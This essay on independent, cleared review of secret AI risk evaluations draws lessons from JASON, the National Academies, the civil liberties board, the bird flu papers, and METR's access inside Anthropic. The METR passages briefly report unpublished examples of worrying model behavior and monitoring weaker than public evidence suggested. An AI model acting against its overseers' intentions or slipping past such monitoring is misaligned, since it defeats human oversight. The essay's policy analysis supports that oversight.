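The error rates would be the hardest part to produce, because testers rarely know for certain how dangerous a model is. They could train some copies of a weak model on the relevant material, leave others unchanged, and see how often the method tells them apart. The results might not carry over to a much more capable model, but even a rough range would help readers judge whether their confidence in a verdict should be closer to 67% or 33%.

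The agency reports the grader's dissent but leaves out the technical reasons, because they might show a weapon maker what was wrong with the plans. It also tells readers what kind of material it has withheld and whether that material gives cause for more or less concern. Officials may sometimes have to leave out whether the concern is greater or smaller. For instance, if they were the only people who knew that a foreign group was stuck, hinting at extra concern might reveal too much.

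The last sentence of the statement is a release rule, and the agency would need to adopt it before seeing any results. Otherwise officials could decide case by case what to release, and readers would have to guess why they had heard about one model and not another. The rule could allow delays while a developer fixes a serious flaw. Software security researchers often give companies about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. During a delay, the agency could still publish running totals, such as 40 models tested, nine flagged and three reports held back.

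The agency should also correct its summaries when a better test contradicts an old one, just as the tear-line directive requires intelligence agencies to tell recipients if they change their view of a source's credibility. An outsider with access to the secret version would still have to confirm that the summary matched it and that officials had followed the rule on corrections.

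## Cleared advisers and independent reviewers

A government can get an outside review of an agency's secret evidence by giving clearances to people who don't work there, such as university scientists, retired officials or lawyers. They read the evidence, question the staff who produced it, and publish a judgment that leaves the secrets out. Unlike special advocates in British courts, who see secret evidence but act for one side in one case, these reviewers write for anyone who needs to know whether the agency is right.

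The judgment of cleared advisers and independent reviewers adds something to the agency's own summary only if they could have disagreed with the agency and told people so. That depends a lot on who picks them, what they can see and who can delay their report.

### The lifelong duty to submit writings

The nondisclosure agreement that comes with a clearance has no end date, but the standard version doesn't require people to submit their writing for review before publishing it. People who receive sensitive compartmented information sign a second agreement that requires this for life. The review requirement covers any writing that contains such information or might derive from it, and the agency promises an answer within 30 working days. An AI researcher who advised on the NSA's hacking tests would probably have to sign the second agreement, and might then need permission for the rest of their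 career to publish papers on how models find software flaws.

The courts have enforced this duty strictly. In 1977 Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government didn't claim that the book contained any secrets, but in 1980 the Supreme Court made Snepp hand over everything he had earned from it. In 2021 a federal appeals court rejected five former officials' challenge to the system.

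Reviews can also become political. In 2020 a career official spent about four months reviewing the memoir of John Bolton, a former national security adviser to President Trump, and concluded that no secrets remained in it. The White House then had a political appointee review the book again, and he disagreed. An adviser who wanted to criticize an administration's AI testing could reasonably worry about the same treatment.

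These rules shrink the pool of possible reviewers. The people best able to judge an AI test tend to publish often and quickly, so some of them will refuse to sign. Clearances also normally require American citizenship, which many leading AI researchers in the United States don't have.

### Four groups of reviewers

Four American bodies show how much the arrangements can vary:

| Body | Who chooses the reviewers | Who controls publication |
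|---|---|---|
| JASON | Its existing members | The agency that commissioned the study |
| National Academies committees on the nuclear test ban | The Academies | The Academies, after a government security review |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | The president, with the Senate's consent | The board, after agencies check the text for secrets |
| National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity | The health secretary | The government, which receives the board's advice |

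JASON is a group of a few dozen academic scientists that has worked on technical problems for the government each summer since 1960. In 1995 President Clinton was deciding whether to seek a complete ban on nuclear tests or one that allowed small explosions. A JASON panel, which included four current or former staff of the weapons laboratories, studied the classified data and found that small tests would add little to what the laboratories could learn in other ways. Clinton announced his support for a complete ban that August, within days of receiving the panel's conclusions. He had other reasons, but the panel's findings made it harder to argue that a complete ban would ruin the arsenal.

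In 2006 the group reviewed secret studies of how plutonium ages. Officials had been assuming that the plutonium cores of American warheads might last 45 to 60 years. JASON concluded that most types would last at least 100, and the NNSA published the figure. Members of Congress who doubted the need for a new warhead could quote it in public, and Congress soon stopped paying for the warhead. One number gave them most of what they needed without revealing anything useful about warhead design. (In 2019 JASON was more cautious and urged the government to resume making the cores.)

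JASON has been able to resist pressure from its sponsors because its members have university jobs and several agencies pay for its work. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, wanted JASON to admit three people DARPA had picked. JASON refused and lost its contract, but another Pentagon office took over the contract within months. When the Pentagon tried to end JASON's contract in 2019, the National Nuclear Security Administration gave it one instead.

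The National Academies, a private nonprofit organization that advises the government on science, reviewed the test ban after the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Some senators had doubted that anyone could detect small secret tests. The first committee reported in July 2002 that the treaty's monitoring network could detect and identify explosions as small as 100 tons in hard rock across Europe, Asia, North America and North Africa. That was a fiftieth of the five-kiloton threshold the experts at Geneva had settled on in 1958. A country that muffled a test in a large underground cavity couldn't be confident of hiding more than one or two kilotons.

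The second committee reported in March 2012 that monitoring had improved further and that the United States could maintain its weapons without testing, provided it kept funding the necessary work. Seismologists could check much of the monitoring analysis against open data but had to trust the committee about the warheads. The committee's openness about monitoring probably made it easier to trust.

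The 2012 report is said to have spent about a year in security review. The delay may not have mattered much, because the Obama administration never brought the treaty back to the Senate for a vote. A year's delay would do more harm to a report on an AI model.

The civil liberties board contradicted official claims most directly. In June 2013, after the leak about the telephone-records program, officials said that NSA surveillance had contributed to successes in 54 terrorism cases. Twelve of these involved the telephone records. The board reviewed those twelve and reported in January 2014 that it couldn't find one involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a "concrete difference" to the outcome. In only one case had the records arguably helped identify an unknown suspect, a San Diego man who had sent money to a Somali militant group but wasn't planning an attack.

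The officials' claim was loosely true, since the records had contributed something. The board could ask what would have happened without them, and often the FBI already had the information. A reviewer of an AI uplift test would need to ask the same kind of question.

Three of the board's five members also concluded that the program was illegal and should end. The other two published dissents arguing, among other things, that the majority took too narrow a view of the program's value. Congress ended bulk collection the next year.

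The board's report was influential, but the board itself has been far from secure. It began inside the White House, whose staff made more than 200 changes to its first report in 2007. One member, Lanny Davis, resigned in protest, and Congress made the board an independent agency that year. In January 2025 President Trump removed the three members whom Democrats had selected, leaving one member, too few for the board to act formally. Two of the three sued and won in the trial court, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have put new limits on the independence of federal agencies, so a president might be able to remove the members of a similar AI board just as easily.

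### The bird flu papers

The biosecurity board dealt with a problem very similar to the one AI testers face. By 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In December the board advised the journals to publish the conclusions but leave out the details needed to copy the work. Officials then tried but couldn't find a practical way to send the details only to scientists who needed them, partly because of export controls.

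At the end of March 2012 the board met again, read revised papers and heard a classified briefing. It now unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper, and voted 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's after some further changes. In explaining the decision publicly, members said that the revised paper made clear that Fouchier's virus was less deadly than people had feared, and that knowing the mutations could help scientists watch for them in wild birds, but they couldn't describe the briefing.

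Michael Osterholm, who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained in a letter to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) that officials had arranged the meeting to favor publication. He called the classified briefing one of the most useless he had ever attended. The NIH, which had funded both studies and ran the board's staff, denied any bias. The reversal alone isn't good evidence of pressure, since the papers had changed. But outsiders couldn't tell how much the briefing had mattered, and they learned of Osterholm's complaint only because someone leaked the letter.

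### Can outsiders trust people who know the secrets?

Critics worry that cleared advisers come to depend on the agencies they advise. An agency decides whom to invite back, and advisers who enjoy the work may soften their criticism without noticing. How often this happens is hard to measure, because nobody publishes the criticisms that advisers held back. JASON's 1995 report on nuclear testing is some evidence against the worry, because it found little need for the small tests that the heads of the weapons laboratories had wanted to keep. Advisers are probably more independent if they have another job and the agency can't choose their successors.

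The public also can't fully question advisers about classified work. In 2009 JASON found that the government could extend the lives of existing warheads for decades without losing confidence in them. The NNSA released only the executive summary. The directors of the three weapons laboratories then told a member of Congress that the summary understated the difficulties. Both groups had clearances, and people who had read only the summary couldn't tell which was right. Independent review is still usually better than having only the laboratories' opinion, because the reviewers can answer questions about their methods and members of Congress can question both sides in a closed hearing.

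Advisers may also make weak evidence look stronger. In September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash near the South Atlantic, the usual sign of a nuclear explosion in the air. A White House panel of cleared scientists concluded the next year that the flash probably didn't come from a nuclear explosion. Many intelligence analysts disagreed, and many historians now think Israel had tested a weapon. The panel may have judged honestly, but its verdict was convenient for President Carter, who would otherwise have had to respond to a secret test by a friendly country.

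Good reviewers reduce this risk by grading the evidence separately from the conclusion. If cleared outsiders had reviewed the 2002 Iraq estimate and asked only whether it was plausible, they might well have approved it. Reporting how little recent information it was based on would have been more useful.

### Outside assessors for the NSA's benchmark

In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed adding outside assessors to the classified benchmarking process in Executive Order 14409. The Defense Department would appoint them from its federally funded research and development centers, nonprofits that do long-term technical work for the government. The federation named four centers: a national security center at MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

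These centers already have secure buildings and suitable staff, so they could start fairly soon. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't need money from the developers whose models they would assess. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal is based on FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors examine a product and officials decide whether to authorize it. The proposal acknowledges that an extra step would take time and money.

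The proposal protects assessors from AI companies better than it protects them from the NSA. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors and pays for much of their work. The Institute for Defense Analyses' center has done mathematics and code-breaking research for the NSA for decades. Its experts would probably be among the best at spotting a mistake in the benchmark, but they would be checking the work of their main customer. Some of the Energy Department's national laboratories, which are also federally funded centers, could do the assessments while getting most of their funding from a department other than Defense.

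Even assessors who are too close to the NSA could catch plain technical errors, such as a test that gives one model more computing power than another. They would be less convincing on whether the NSA had set the right threshold, which is partly a political judgment. The public would gain little if the assessors reported only to the agencies.

### METR inside Anthropic

AI companies have a similar problem with their own secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish all its safety evidence because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. On October 15, the company announced that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, the nonprofit evaluator.

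*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, describes the access Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluator. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk team. They can't see customer data or legally privileged material, and normally can't see how the models are built internally. Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing, but it can require cuts in categories that the two agreed on in advance, and only in those. Anthropic makes the final decision on whether a passage falls into one of them. METR may tell the public how much access it actually had.

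Anthropic compares the team to the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because a bank examiner has legal authority and METR has only what Anthropic chooses to give it. METR is also small, and has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. These are serious weaknesses, but METR's published reviews don't read like the work of an evaluator that defers to the company it reviews.

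In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, partly because of evidence that came out later, but judged the report's own evidence "inadequate to establish this". It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

METR was harsher in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by acting against people's intentions, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They doubted that the report's methods would reliably have detected a higher risk. According to 春夏冬, the unpublished version of Anthropic's report included examples of worrying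 behavior and how the company's monitoring had responded. These examples led METR to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and the reviewers could tell readers to be more worried without describing any of them.

This review came out five days after the new terms, but the reviewers had started under the old ones, which let Anthropic veto the review or cut any part of it. Anthropic cut nothing. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much faster the company was improving its models. Anthropic could again cut any information that wasn't public, perhaps because this work had begun in August, but this time METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

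METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, although it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. The assessment drew on about fifteen interviews over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know roughly where the gaps are.

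METR's review still showed that Anthropic's public summary was less precise than the private version. The company had said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Brinsa also reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster.

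*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) had argued in September that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra works at METR but wrote it in a personal capacity. If evaluators publish only verdicts, outsiders can't tell a careful evaluator from a friendly one, and companies can get away with hiring friendly ones. Reviewers of classified tests would have even less freedom to publish than METR had in November, so outsiders would have to judge them mostly by their record, including how often they had disagreed with their hosts and been right.

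### Rules for an AI review panel

If Congress wanted cleared reviewers for the NSA's benchmark, it would first have to decide who appoints them. Neither the NSA nor the developers should have that power. The Federation of American Scientists suggests in its clearinghouse proposal that a federal body accredit auditors and assign them to companies, which would pay an opt-in fee. Something similar could work for classified tests, with the National Academies nominating reviewers for fixed terms. A president may still be able to remove them, as the civil liberties board shows, so placing some reviewers in an organization outside the executive branch would help.

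The reviewers would need to see everything, including the test questions, the transcripts and a list of every model tested. They should also choose which tests to examine. Suppose an agency had run 40 tests and made a serious mistake in four. Reviewers who picked ten tests at random would have about a 70% chance of finding at least one of the four. If the agency picked the ten, the chance could be zero. Reviewers should be on the access lists for all the relevant compartments, so that someone can compare the findings. They should also be able to run the models themselves, which Brinsa says METR neither asked for nor got in its November assessment.

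Each reviewer needs the right to publish a signed dissent, subject to the same security check as the main report. Readers could then see a split like the one on the civil liberties board as soon as the report came out. The biosecurity board published its 12–6 vote, but readers learned only from the leaked letter what one of the six thought had gone wrong.

Finally, the security review needs a deadline, perhaps 30 days. Officials would have to identify the passages they objected to and give written reasons. The reviewers could disclose that officials had made cuts and say whether the cuts affected their conclusions. If officials missed the deadline, the full text couldn't be released automatically, because it might contain a real secret. But Congress could let the reviewers publish their verdict, the vote and the number of disputed passages on day 31, and send the full report to its committees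 while the dispute continued.
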